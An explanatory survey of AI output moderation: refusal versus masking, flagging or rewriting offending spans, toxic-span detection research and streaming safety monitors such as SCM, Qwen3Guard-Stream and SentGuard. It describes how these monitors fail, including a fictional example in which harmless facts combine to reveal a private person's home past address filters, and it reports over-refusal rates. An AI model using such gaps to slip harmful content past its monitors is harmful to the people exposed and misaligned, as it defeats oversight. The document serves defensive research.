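# Flagging or repairing the offending part of an AI response, or refusing the whole

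## What a safety system decides about a response

Output moderation means checking what an AI language model writes and acting on text that breaks a safety policy or states something false. The simplest systems either show the user the whole answer or replace it with a refusal. When only one sentence in a long answer is faulty, a system can instead stop the answer partway, cover or rewrite the sentence, or mark it and let the reader judge. Developers can also train the model to leave such sentences out. The choice depends largely on whether the system can identify which words are at fault or only that the answer is bad.

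### How a model writes, and where safety acts

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, so that 100 tokens come to roughly 75 words. The model produces its answer one token at a time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the step as

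$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the user's request and y_{<t} is everything the model has written so far. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token, then draws the next token, y_t, from those probabilities. It adds y_t to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. Chat services usually show the words as they arrive, so the user may have read most of the answer before a complete version exists to inspect.

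Safety measures apply at two places, one of which is the model's own training. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a large body of text, which does not by itself make the model good at answering questions. Further training on chosen data (fine-tuning) and on people's rankings of sample texts then shapes its behavior, including whether it declines dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and conduct it intends for its model Claude. Such training can target part of an answer as well as the whole. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes a passage under which Claude may decline "all or part of a task" without giving reasons, so long as it is open about not helping. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful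 answer within the safety policy, has a similar aim.

The other place is a separate filter, a classifier outside the model that checks the request, the answer or both. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that most commercial deployments now filter both requests and answers. Checking requests alone is not enough, because a harmless-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a question about pesticide toxicity leads to an answer that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

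According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developers who build on Claude receive different results depending on which safety measure acts. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier that interrupts an answer in progress sends a special stop signal. Requests that fail the input checks produce an error code.

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely, and it tends to affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Lenin and colleagues mention a nurse who needs overdose thresholds, a historian of chemical attacks in the First World War, and a security engineer who has to understand an exploit in order to patch it.

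### Four decisions

A safety system makes four decisions about a response: whether it violates the policy, where the violation is, when during generation the system can detect it, and what to do about it.

A safety system can judge a response as a whole, giving the entire text one verdict such as safe or unsafe. Lenin and colleagues base this verdict on content alone, so a response that opens by declining but then gives the dangerous procedure counts as unsafe, whatever its tone. The verdict doesn't show how much of the response is harmful, and an unsafe response may consist almost entirely of harmless sentences.

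Locating the offending part of a response requires a span, a continuous stretch of text with a start and an end. Many systems have less than that. The training data for HaloGuard 2.0 mark an "onset", the first character of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe, and label every token from there on as unsafe, including any harmless ones. An onset is enough to cut a response off, but to mask a phrase and keep what comes after it, a system must also locate the end of the phrase.

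The timing of a safety check matters because the text arrives in pieces. A filter can run after every token, at the end of each sentence, or once at the end of the response. Yu and colleagues treat these as points on one scale, where checking later gives the filter more context but lets more text through first. Half a sentence is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. Unlike a filter that reads the finished answer, a monitor that checks the text as it streams can therefore stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or detect harm only after the user has read it.

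When the text is scanned also limits the remedies. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can hold each chunk of text until it has scanned it, or send chunks at once and scan them in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that masking does not work in the background mode. By the time the scan is done, the words are already on the user's screen.

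Whoever runs the application chooses what happens after a detection. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three options: block the content and show a set message, mask the item with a tag such as {EMAIL}, or take no action and only report the finding. Masking is available only for the filters that look for sensitive information such as names and addresses. The page's sample report from a violence filter shows why. It gives a category, a confidence level and the fact of detection, but not the position of the offending text, which masking requires.

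### Two answers about a private person

Suppose a user asks about Ruth Calder, a fictional person who organises a seed swap in the fictional town of Aldermere. The two possible answers below differ only in sentences 3, 6 and 9.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth Calder organises the seed swap that takes place in Aldermere every March. | Same as A |
| 2 | Calder started it in 2016 with a folding table and about forty packets of beans. | Same as A |
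| 3 | Around two hundred people now come each year, some from neighbouring counties. | Calder works at the pharmacy beside Aldermere station. |
| 4 | Visitors bring labelled seed and take home the same number of packets. | Same as A |
| 5 | Calder has a particular interest in old varieties of climbing bean. | Same as A |
| 6 | Calder lives at 14 Tanner's Row, Aldermere. | Calder lives in the Orchard Side neighbourhood. |
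| 7 | The local paper printed an interview about the swap in 2022. | Same as A |
| 8 | In it Calder advised beginners to save seed from peas before trying squash. | Same as A |
| 9 | The swap charges no entry fee and pays for the hall through donations. | Calder walks home from work at noon each day, two minutes each way, to let the dog out. |
| 10 | Anyone who wants a table can write to the hall committee in January. | Same as A |

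Suppose the policy forbids revealing where a private person lives, and Answer A breaks this rule in sentence 6. That sentence would do the harm on its own, and deleting it would remove the harm. An answer has an offending span when part of it meets both of these conditions.

Answer B breaks the same policy, but a reader needs a map to work out where Calder lives. Orchard Side has sixty houses, and only one is within two minutes' walk of the station pharmacy. Without the neighbourhood, a couple of dozen flats around the station would also fit. Without the length of the walk, all sixty houses would fit, and without the employer, the reader wouldn't know where the walk starts. Deleting any one of the three sentences that give these facts would therefore protect Calder, but none of them is harmful by itself, and nothing in the text singles one out as the offending sentence. The shortest continuous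 passage containing all three runs from sentence 3 to sentence 9 and includes four harmless sentences about seeds. The harm begins at sentence 9 only because that sentence supplies the last of the three facts, so it would begin at a different sentence if the facts came in a different order.

Cases like B are neither new nor rare. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) traces the empirical evidence for this "mosaic" effect to 1951, when most of a classified order of battle was reproduced from public sources alone. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that takes minimal details about a person, usually a name and an affiliation, and assembles a profile from public pages. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost under three dollars, and more than 90% of the facts were correct. They distinguish identifiers that a page states outright, facts that a single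 text only implies, and patterns that emerge only when several sources are combined. Sentence 6 of answer A is an outright identifier. The location in answer B is implied by a single text, though the model may well have gathered the three facts from three different places.

The available actions do quite different things to the two answers:

| Action | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The address goes, and so do nine harmless sentences. | The home stays private; all ten sentences go. |
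| Stop midway | If the system checks text before sending it, sentences 1 to 5 arrive. If it sends text first, the address may arrive too. | Stopping before sentence 9 works if the monitor connects it with sentences 3 and 6. |
| Mask | "Calder lives at {ADDRESS}." The rest survives. | An address filter has no street address to cover. |
| Rewrite | "Calder lives in Aldermere." | The rewriter has to notice the combination, then pick a sentence to blur. |
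| Flag for the reader | The address stays legible. | The flags show the reader which sentences to combine. |

Masking suits answer A almost perfectly. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* defines the address type of personally identifiable information (PII) to include a street and house number, but not isolated mentions of a city, state or country. A neighbourhood name is a borderline case under that definition. If the filter masked "Orchard Side", it would protect Calder by luck, because it would have detected a type of word and not the inference. Masking Calder's name would achieve nothing in either answer, because the user supplied it.

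Flagging helps when the fault is a false statement that could mislead the reader. Here the person at risk is Calder, who never sees the flag.

### Counting the errors

Four measures recur in research on these systems. Precision is the share of the items a detector marks that really are faulty. Recall is the share of the faulty items that it marks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it marks by mistake. The items can be whole responses, in which case false positives turn into over-refusals wherever the system blocks what it marks, or they can be single tokens or characters. Span F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over tokens or characters:

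$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Answer A has 120 words, or about 160 tokens. Suppose the address takes up 8 of those tokens and a detector marks 12 tokens, 6 of which are in the address. Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, recall is 6/8, or 0.75, and span F1 is 0.60. The detector also marked 6 of the 152 harmless tokens, a false-positive rate of about 4%. This rate is low even though half the marks are wrong, because there are so many harmless tokens. Span F1 has several limits, one of which is that it doesn't show whether the two missed address tokens were the house number or a comma and part of the town's name. Answer B has no correct span for an annotator to mark, so there is nothing to compare the detector's marks with.

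### The part or the whole

The main argument for judging the whole response is simplicity. A labeller answers one question per response, the classifier learns one verdict, and the operator needs one rule for acting on it. This also works for answer B, where the verdict "this reveals the home" is correct but any claim about which part reveals it would be arbitrary. Most importantly, a refusal leaves no text to check. If a system removes one sentence and delivers the other nine, someone has to check whether those nine still give the secret away. They don't in answer A, but if a system deleted only sentence 6 from answer B, the rest would narrow the search to a couple of dozen flats, and a reader who knew the neighbourhood from another source would still find the home.

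Local intervention means flagging, masking, deleting or rewriting part of an answer and delivering the rest. The argument for it is that most of the text in a faulty answer is often harmless. Refusing answer A withholds nine good sentences to suppress one. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the sentences of 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, and the model judged 46.0% of the sentences harmful. The rest are not necessarily worth keeping, since many may be introductions and caveats. The argument is stronger when the user asked in good faith. The harmful share was 40.0% in those responses, but the dataset has only 160 of them.

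## Marking the toxic words in online comments

A system has to find the harmful part of a text before it can remove it. An early large test of this ability was SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition in which research teams built systems to mark the characters that made an online comment toxic. People wrote the comments, which averaged about 200 characters, far shorter than a typical chatbot answer. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) that the organisers wanted to help human moderators, who could check a long comment faster if software highlighted the objectionable words.

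### What the annotators marked

The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting service for online publications that shut down in 2017 and released more than two million comments. Crowd workers had already judged about 30,000 of them toxic by majority vote. The organisers built a dataset of 10,629 posts from these, with 7,939 for training, 690 for trial runs and 2,000 for the final test.

The organisers assigned seven annotators to each comment, though some comments had as few as two. The annotators highlighted the words they thought made the comment toxic, and a character counted as toxic if most of them had highlighted it. Most of the spans in the training data were single words. "Stupid" and "idiot" each occurred hundreds of times.

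Agreement between the annotators was moderate. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000.

Some comments had no marked span, although every comment in the dataset had earlier been judged toxic. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) counts 485 of these in the training set and 43 in the trial set, about 6% of each. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports a share of 19.7% in the test set.

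An empty annotation could mean different things. Annotators were instructed to highlight nothing if they thought a comment was harmless, but also if they thought the whole comment was toxic. A comment could also end up with no highlights because annotators chose different words and no character was highlighted by a majority. A moderator would want to publish a harmless comment, remove a wholly toxic one and look again at a disputed one, but the final labels don't distinguish these cases.

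### Scores in 2021

The organisers computed span F1 over the characters of each comment and averaged the results. F1 doesn't work for comments in which the annotators marked nothing, so on those a system scored 1 if it also marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything. These comments made up a fifth of the test set, so a system that never marked a character would have scored 0.197, and one that marked something in every comment could not have scored above 0.803. Many teams reported very poor results on the empty comments because their systems tended to mark something anyway. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Kotyushev, Glazkova and Morozov, 2021) gives the example of a comment about "an asshole skipper" in which the annotators had marked nothing. The team's model marked "asshole", which seems reasonable but scores 0 under the rule.

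The table puts the main results on one scale. Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021) report the figures for random words and for the public list in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. They don't state which comments they used, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate.

| Method | Span F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.12 | Pavlopoulos and colleagues |
| Random words | 0.17 | Salemi and colleagues |
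| Public list of 1,616 hate words | 0.332 | Salemi and colleagues |
| Best word list built from the training data | 0.65 | Pavlopoulos and colleagues |
| Median of the 36 teams that described their systems | 0.68 | Pavlopoulos and colleagues |
| WLV-RIT transformer | 0.68 | Ranasinghe and colleagues |
| Winning system (HITSZ-HLT) | 0.71 | Pavlopoulos and colleagues |

The WLV-RIT team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to label every token as toxic or not. The winners combined three models based on BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to labelling tasks. Two labelled individual words, and the third predicted where a span began and ended. They counted a character as toxic if at least two models marked it.

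A plain word list scored 0.65, which is probably the most telling result. The list contained words that appeared often inside the marked spans of the training data and rarely outside them, and its precision was higher than the winner's. Much of the task, then, consisted of recognising common insults. Longer spans were harder, and one model that Salemi and colleagues tested found 78% of the single-word spans but only 16% of the longer ones in full.

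### What a word list misses and wrongly marks

The public list did half as well as the one built from the training data, partly because many words the annotators marked are not hate words. When Salemi and colleagues added every word with a negative sentiment to the list, the score rose from 0.332 to 0.418. Lists also miss censored spellings such as "f\*\*k" unless someone has added them. If a list contains only "stupid", it marks just the first part of "stupidity". In "piece of crap", a list will usually leave out "of", which the annotators may have included.

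Schouten and colleagues found that one list falsely marked "ho" and "lame" inside the words "somehow blame". Such errors appeared in 31% of the list's faulty predictions on the SemEval comments. Matching only whole words would prevent them, but it would not help with swearing that isn't hostile, such as "you are f\*\*\*ing beautiful", an example from *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025).

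A rude word can mislead even a large language model. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 30,000 items from Civil Comments. GPT-4o wrongly labelled as toxic 674 (49%) of the 1,381 comments that contained an offensive term, and 1,589 (5.6%) of the 28,619 that did not.

### Away from the training data

Insults vary from one website to another, so a system may do worse on comments from a site it was not trained on. Schouten and colleagues tested this with the SemEval data and HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each HateXplain post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label.

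The next table gives the average score on toxic posts when the system is told in advance that they are toxic. The ready-made lists needed no training, so their scores don't change.

| Method | SemEval, trained on SemEval | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Word list built from training data | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
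| Best ready-made word list | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

BERT performed much better than the other methods on data similar to its training data, but worse than an off-the-shelf word list on unfamiliar data. The word list built from training data had done well in the competition, but its performance dropped the most on unfamiliar data. Schouten and colleagues tested no language model other than BERT, so the result may not hold for larger models trained on far more internet text.

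In practice, a moderation system receives both toxic and harmless posts, without labels. The competition included only posts that raters had already judged toxic. To test the effect of this, Schouten and colleagues added harmless comments to the SemEval data until half the comments were harmless, which wasn't necessary for HateXplain because it already had plenty. They then ran the span markers with and without a classifier that first decided whether the whole post was toxic.

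Without the classifier, BERT marked words in 88% of the harmless HateXplain posts and 49% of the harmless SemEval comments. With it, the shares fell to about 19% and 5%. But toxic posts that the classifier missed got no marks, so BERT's score on toxic HateXplain posts dropped from 0.75 to 0.60, although on SemEval it hardly changed. The loss was larger when the classifier was used on a site it wasn't trained on. With a classifier trained on HateXplain, the score of the best ready-made word list on toxic SemEval comments fell from 0.46 to 0.23. A span marker like this can't replace a verdict on the whole text, because without one it marks words in too many harmless posts.

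### Newer language models

By 2025 researchers could ask a general-purpose language model to pick out the toxic words without training it on marked examples. Atil and colleagues tried this on TRuST, a dataset of re-annotated comments from the SemEval task, HateXplain and other collections. GPT-4o scored 0.65, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.53 and OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, 0.49. SpanBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on the task, scored 0.70. GPT-4o marked too many words, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.79, while Claude marked too few, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.45. These scores can't be ranked against those of 2021 because the data and labels differ.

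Scores on Chinese comments were higher. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports a character-level F1 of 0.80 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. A small BERT-style model trained with the paper's own method, on spans that Gemini had helped to mark, reached 0.78. The small model finished in two minutes, while Gemini took about an hour and a half.

The main change since 2021 is that developers no longer need thousands of hand-marked comments to get a usable span marker. A large model can do the marking itself or produce training data for a small one. In these studies, large models do only slightly better than small trained models, or no better, but the studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what the best current systems can do.

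Classifying a whole comment is a separate skill from marking its toxic words. On one Chinese dataset, Li, Shou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without special training, classified 74% of comments correctly, against 84% for their small model. A model that classifies a comment correctly may still point to the wrong words. *HateXScore* (2026), which evaluates models' explanations of their verdicts, found that Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model often quoted irrelevant passages despite competitive accuracy.

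### When annotators choose different words

Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Schouten and colleagues reviewed samples of the systems' mistakes and considered the human label doubtful in 41% of the HateXplain cases and 24% of the SemEval cases.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much HateXplain's annotators agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.42 for the label and 0.49 for the highlighted words. For an average pair of annotators, the words that both marked made up only 35% of the words that either marked, which corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.5.

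Software can score higher than that. The best method in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reached 0.60 on HateXplain, and the best model that Muscato and colleagues trained reached 0.68. These scores don't mean that software outperforms people, because the researchers compared it with the annotators' combined highlights, which are easier to match than one person's choices. A perfect score would mean matching a combination that perhaps no single annotator chose.

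In one of their examples, a post attacks supporters of immigration and calls them "idiot liberal progressives". All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic" and "progressives", but only one marked "idiot". A majority vote therefore keeps those three words and drops the one plain insult. A word list would probably flag "idiot" and miss "immigration". Deleting only the words chosen by one method would leave either the insult or the hostility towards immigrants in place.

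### Toxicity without a toxic word

The competition asked for spans only "when detecting such spans is possible", so the organisers knew that some comments had none. Kotyushev and colleagues note that a sarcastic post can suggest that people of some origin are inferior without containing a word that a reader could single out. TRuST gives a rough measure of how common such cases are. Its annotators could mark either particular words or the entire sentence, and they marked the entire sentence in 33% of the toxic examples.

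A different approach is to write down what a comment implies. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* for Reddit comments in six languages, showing annotators the preceding conversation. The annotators wrote out the main toxic implication, then recorded whom it concerned, what it claimed about them and whether the commenter seemed to believe or want it. They also marked the words that expressed the claim.

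In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainian refugees in Poland think it's okay to join a protest in "a country that isnt theirs". The annotators read this as a claim that the refugees were behaving badly. They marked the words about participating in a protest in someone else's country, though the same words would be harmless in a news report. Cutting them would leave a question with no content, which amounts to removing the whole comment.

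Annotators find it hard to agree on such readings. Across the six languages, the average kappa was 0.42 for whether a comment was potentially toxic and 0.19 for whether the implication was sarcastic. Schouten, Markov and Vossen examined the disagreements over 47 English comments and found that many came from compatible answers to the same question. Most of the rest came from different readings that the annotators accepted as valid, so more careful annotation would not remove them.

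Quotation causes problems even when everyone can see the quoted words. Later in the same thread, the first user dismisses the protesters' cause as "cultural imperialism", and the annotators marked that phrase as the toxic claim. The other user repeats it to object, and the annotators labelled the reply as counterspeech. A filter that deleted the phrase wherever it appeared would also damage the reply.

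## Monitors that stop a response midway

A streaming monitor checks a response while the model is still writing it and can stop the response partway. The span markers in the previous section worked only on finished comments.

Such a monitor scores every token or sentence, but developers usually can't use the scores to find and delete the harmful words instead of stopping the response, because they train the monitor to judge whether the response should continue. A token can get a high score because of what came before it or what will probably come next. Four monitors from 2025 and 2026 show how this happens. All four use the text of the conversation, unlike Anthropic's probes, which use the model's internal activations.

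### Labels made from parts of speech

The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) comes closest to marking individual words. Li and colleagues trained it on FineHarm, their dataset of about 29,000 requests and responses, in which every token is labeled harmful or harmless. Datasets like the SemEval comments could not replace FineHarm because the posts are short and people had to mark them by hand.

Li and colleagues therefore labeled the words by rule. A language model split each response into sentences and judged whether each sentence was harmful. The rule then labeled every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences "harmful", using a part-of-speech tagger to find them, and labeled all other words harmless. In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, the model judged 46.0% of the sentences harmful, and the rule labeled 32.8% of the words harmful.

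One FineHarm response answers four requests: sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email, and suggest a healthy breakfast. Its hacking steps begin with "Find the victim's email address". The rule labels "find", "victim", "email" and "address" as harmful, though none is harmful by itself and the same words could appear in advice to a police officer. The rule can also miss the words that matter most, because part-of-speech taggers usually put numbers in a separate class. It would count the house number in "Calder lives at 14 Tanner's Row, Aldermere" as harmless, along with the quantities in a recipe for a poison.

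Li and colleagues had tried two other ways of finding the harmful words. One marked the tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to make the text harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. Deletion is close to what a local intervention needs, but the instructions to GPT-4o-mini contained strange examples. One example cut "regardless of" from a sentence about treating others with respect. The researchers checked the results by hand and considered neither method reliable.

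They also trained a monitor on each set of labels and measured its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising harmless and harmful responses. The part-of-speech labels produced a macro F1 of 0.979, against 0.928 for deletion and 0.899 for the comparison of probabilities. The test shows which labels help a monitor judge whole responses, so a set of labels could score highest even if it marked the wrong words.

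### From token scores to a stop

SCM is a small language model, Qwen2.5, with its usual output layer replaced. At each token it computes a score between 0 and 1 from the request and the response so far. During training it also has a second scorer, which judges the complete response from its last token. Li and colleagues trained both with a loss, a number that training tries to make small, in three parts:

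$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

L_tok is large when the token scores disagree with the FineHarm labels, and L_hol is large when the verdict on the whole response is wrong. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. L_logic links the two levels through a rule: if the response is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful. With c_hol as the score of the whole response and c_tok as the highest score of any token, the probability that the rule holds is

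$$P = 1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = -\log P$$

Suppose the monitor scores a response at 0.9 but its highest-scoring token at only 0.2. Then P is 0.28 and L_logic is about 1.27. If one token scores 0.95 instead, P rises to about 0.96 and L_logic falls to about 0.05. Because the formula uses only the highest token score, this part of the loss trains the monitor to give at least one token in a harmful response a high score, but doesn't specify which one.

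The formula also works in only one direction. If c_hol is 0, P is 1 whatever the token scores are, so L_logic doesn't penalize high token scores in a harmless response. Only L_tok penalizes them, since every word of a harmless response is labeled harmless.

When deployed, SCM keeps only the token scorer. It counts the tokens whose score exceeds a threshold and stops the response when the count reaches k, which was 4 in the main results. The tokens don't have to be next to each other, so scattered false alarms in a long answer can add up and stop it. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

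The next table compares SCM with ordinary classifiers built from the same models. The middle column shows how a classifier trained on complete responses performed on unfinished ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Classifier, complete response | Same classifier, unfinished response | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.956 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.982 | 0.878 | 0.979 |
| 7 billion | 0.928 | 0.786 | 0.975 |

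The largest ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless responses when it judged them while they were still incomplete. SCM of the same size flagged about 2%, so training on partial text clearly matters. SCM's macro F1 stayed above 0.95 at every size. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%.

These scores probably overstate SCM's performance. To get consistent labels, Li and colleagues dropped every harmless response in which the labelling model had found a harmful sentence. They kept 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless responses they had collected. Many of the excluded responses presumably looked dangerous in places, and those are the ones a streaming monitor is most likely to stop by mistake.

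The results show even less about how well monitors locate the harmful part, because Li and colleagues scored only whole responses. Since the four-part answer is harmful, a monitor would get full credit whether it stopped the answer during the poem or at the hacking steps. In both cases, the user would never get the breakfast recipe.

SCM also reacts to words that are harmless in themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a response explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and gives a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway. Li and colleagues count SCM's reaction to "However" as a success. It is one if the aim is to stop the response, but deleting only that word would leave the guide intact.

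Li and colleagues tried one use of SCM's scores in which location could matter. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and normally treats each answer as a unit. They used the scores to weight the tokens of the rejected answers, so that training would push hardest against the harmful ones. GPT-4.1 then rated the trained model's answers for harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings were higher than with ordinary DPO for emotional harm (7.2 versus 2.6) and insults (7.6 versus 6.5), but lower for physical harm (3.9 versus 5.7). The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly weighted tokens, which would have shown whether the positions of the high scores mattered.

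### Finding the token where harm begins

Most monitors look for the onset, the point at which a response turns harmful, rather than trying to label each harmful word. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a safety model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges complete texts, while Qwen3Guard-Stream judges a response token by token.

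Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. One head judges the user's request and can interrupt the conversation before any answer appears. Another judges the response. For each token t, it turns the model's internal representation h_t into three probabilities:

$$y_t = \text{Softmax}\big(W_{\text{risk}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}\,h_t)\big)$$

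The matrices W are learned in training, LayerNorm keeps the numbers in a steady range, and Softmax makes the three results, for safe, controversial and unsafe, add up to 1. Text is controversial if the verdict depends on the context or the operator's policy. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to be strict and another to be lenient, and labeled text controversial when the two disagreed. An operator can run the monitor in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through.

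Zhao and colleagues had labels for whole responses and needed to find the onset in each unsafe one. They cut the response off after each token and had several language models continue it. A cut-off point became a candidate if Qwen3Guard-Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial. This test alone can place the onset too early, because a model may write something harmful after a harmless beginning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, therefore also judged the text up to the cut, without considering what might follow. The first token that passed both tests became the onset.

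Every token from the onset to the end then received the label of the whole response. In one example from the report, a user asks how to give themselves carbon monoxide poisoning, and annotators placed the onset in the second of the answer's four sentences. The fourth sentence advises the user to ventilate the home and have gas appliances serviced, which is sound safety advice. A monitor trained on such labels learns to score that sentence as unsafe, so its scores can't show which later sentences to keep.

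In tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged a response only if it judged two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, so a single odd token could not stop an answer. On English responses, its largest version had an average F1 of 81.1 out of 100, against 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which judged the complete text. On Chinese responses, the scores were 85.0 and 87.1. Judging unfinished text therefore lowered the averages by only two to three points. These averages use whichever of the strict and loose modes did better on each benchmark, so an operator who must pick one mode in advance should expect slightly lower scores.

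Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the monitor finds where unsafe content begins. Annotators had trouble agreeing on a token, so they marked the earliest unsafe sentence, and the researchers removed responses where the annotators disagreed. In the 813 that remained, the first flagged token fell within the marked sentence about 86% of the time. A further 569 responses included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and loosely written, before its answer. For these, the researchers report a weaker measure. The monitor detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

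The 86% is weak evidence that Qwen3Guard-Stream can locate harm. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) used the same 813 responses in *Predict, Don't React* and noted that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A program that flagged the first word of every response would therefore have found the right sentence more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. Such a program would also stop every harmless answer, but the test doesn't measure that error because all 813 responses are unsafe.

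*NExT-Guard* (2026) reports a more direct test. People marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the harmful parts were easy to find. The largest versions of SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop well before the first marked token. The paper's own monitor, which needs no token labels for training, stopped at positions that closely matched the human marks. However, the paper compares the overall distributions of positions, which could match even if the monitor stopped too early in some responses and too late in others.

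Stopping a response before its harmful part appears is not a serious fault if the purpose is to halt a response that was going to be harmful, since the user loses only a few harmless words. It is a fault if a system uses the stopping point to decide what to cut, because the system would delete a harmless passage and still have to find the harmful one.

Better tests need responses in which the harm comes late. According to *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe responses turn harmful near the start, so few examples begin with a long safe passage. The report also criticises token labels made by marking the content words of harmful sentences, as FineHarm's were, because they don't reliably show where the harm begins. Its own test cases include harmful answers that begin with background information or disclaimers, and answers to several questions where only a later one is dangerous.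 Its annotators judge the text up to the end of each sentence rather than isolated tokens.

Developers can also avoid having to search for where the offending part of a response begins. Lenin and colleagues choose that point themselves when they generate the training responses for HaloGuard 2.0. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with labels for whole responses, and the monitor refines its own targets for each token during training.

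### Holding back one sentence

SentGuard, the monitor that Yu and colleagues built, checks the response at the end of each sentence and shows the user only text that has passed. To avoid a pause after every sentence, the model keeps writing while SentGuard checks:

| The model writes | SentGuard checks | The user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Sentence 2 | Sentence 1 | Nothing yet |
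| Sentence 3 | Sentences 1 and 2 | Sentence 1 |
| Sentence 4 | Sentences 1 to 3 | Sentences 1 and 2 |

If the check of sentences 1 to 3 fails, the user never sees sentence 3. The buffer would also help with answer B about Ruth Calder, in which three individually harmless facts together reveal a home. SentGuard would receive all three facts before the user saw the last one, though it would still have to detect what they reveal together.

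The "sentences" are shorter than ordinary ones because the software ends one at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, even inside decimal numbers and web addresses. They averaged about 10 tokens in the test responses, so detection "within two sentences" means within roughly 20 tokens, or an eighth of an average response.

Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one adds little delay. A check takes 36 milliseconds on average, and a model writing 160 tokens per second needs about 62 milliseconds to write 10 tokens, so each check finishes before the model completes the next sentence. In a simulation at this speed, the final check added the only delay, which was 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds over 16 sentences.

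Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations, to train SentGuard. Partial responses are labeled "safe" if they end before the first unsafe sentence and "unsafe" if they extend past it. On WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark from another research group, training on partial responses as well as complete ones raised the share of unsafe responses that SentGuard detected within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

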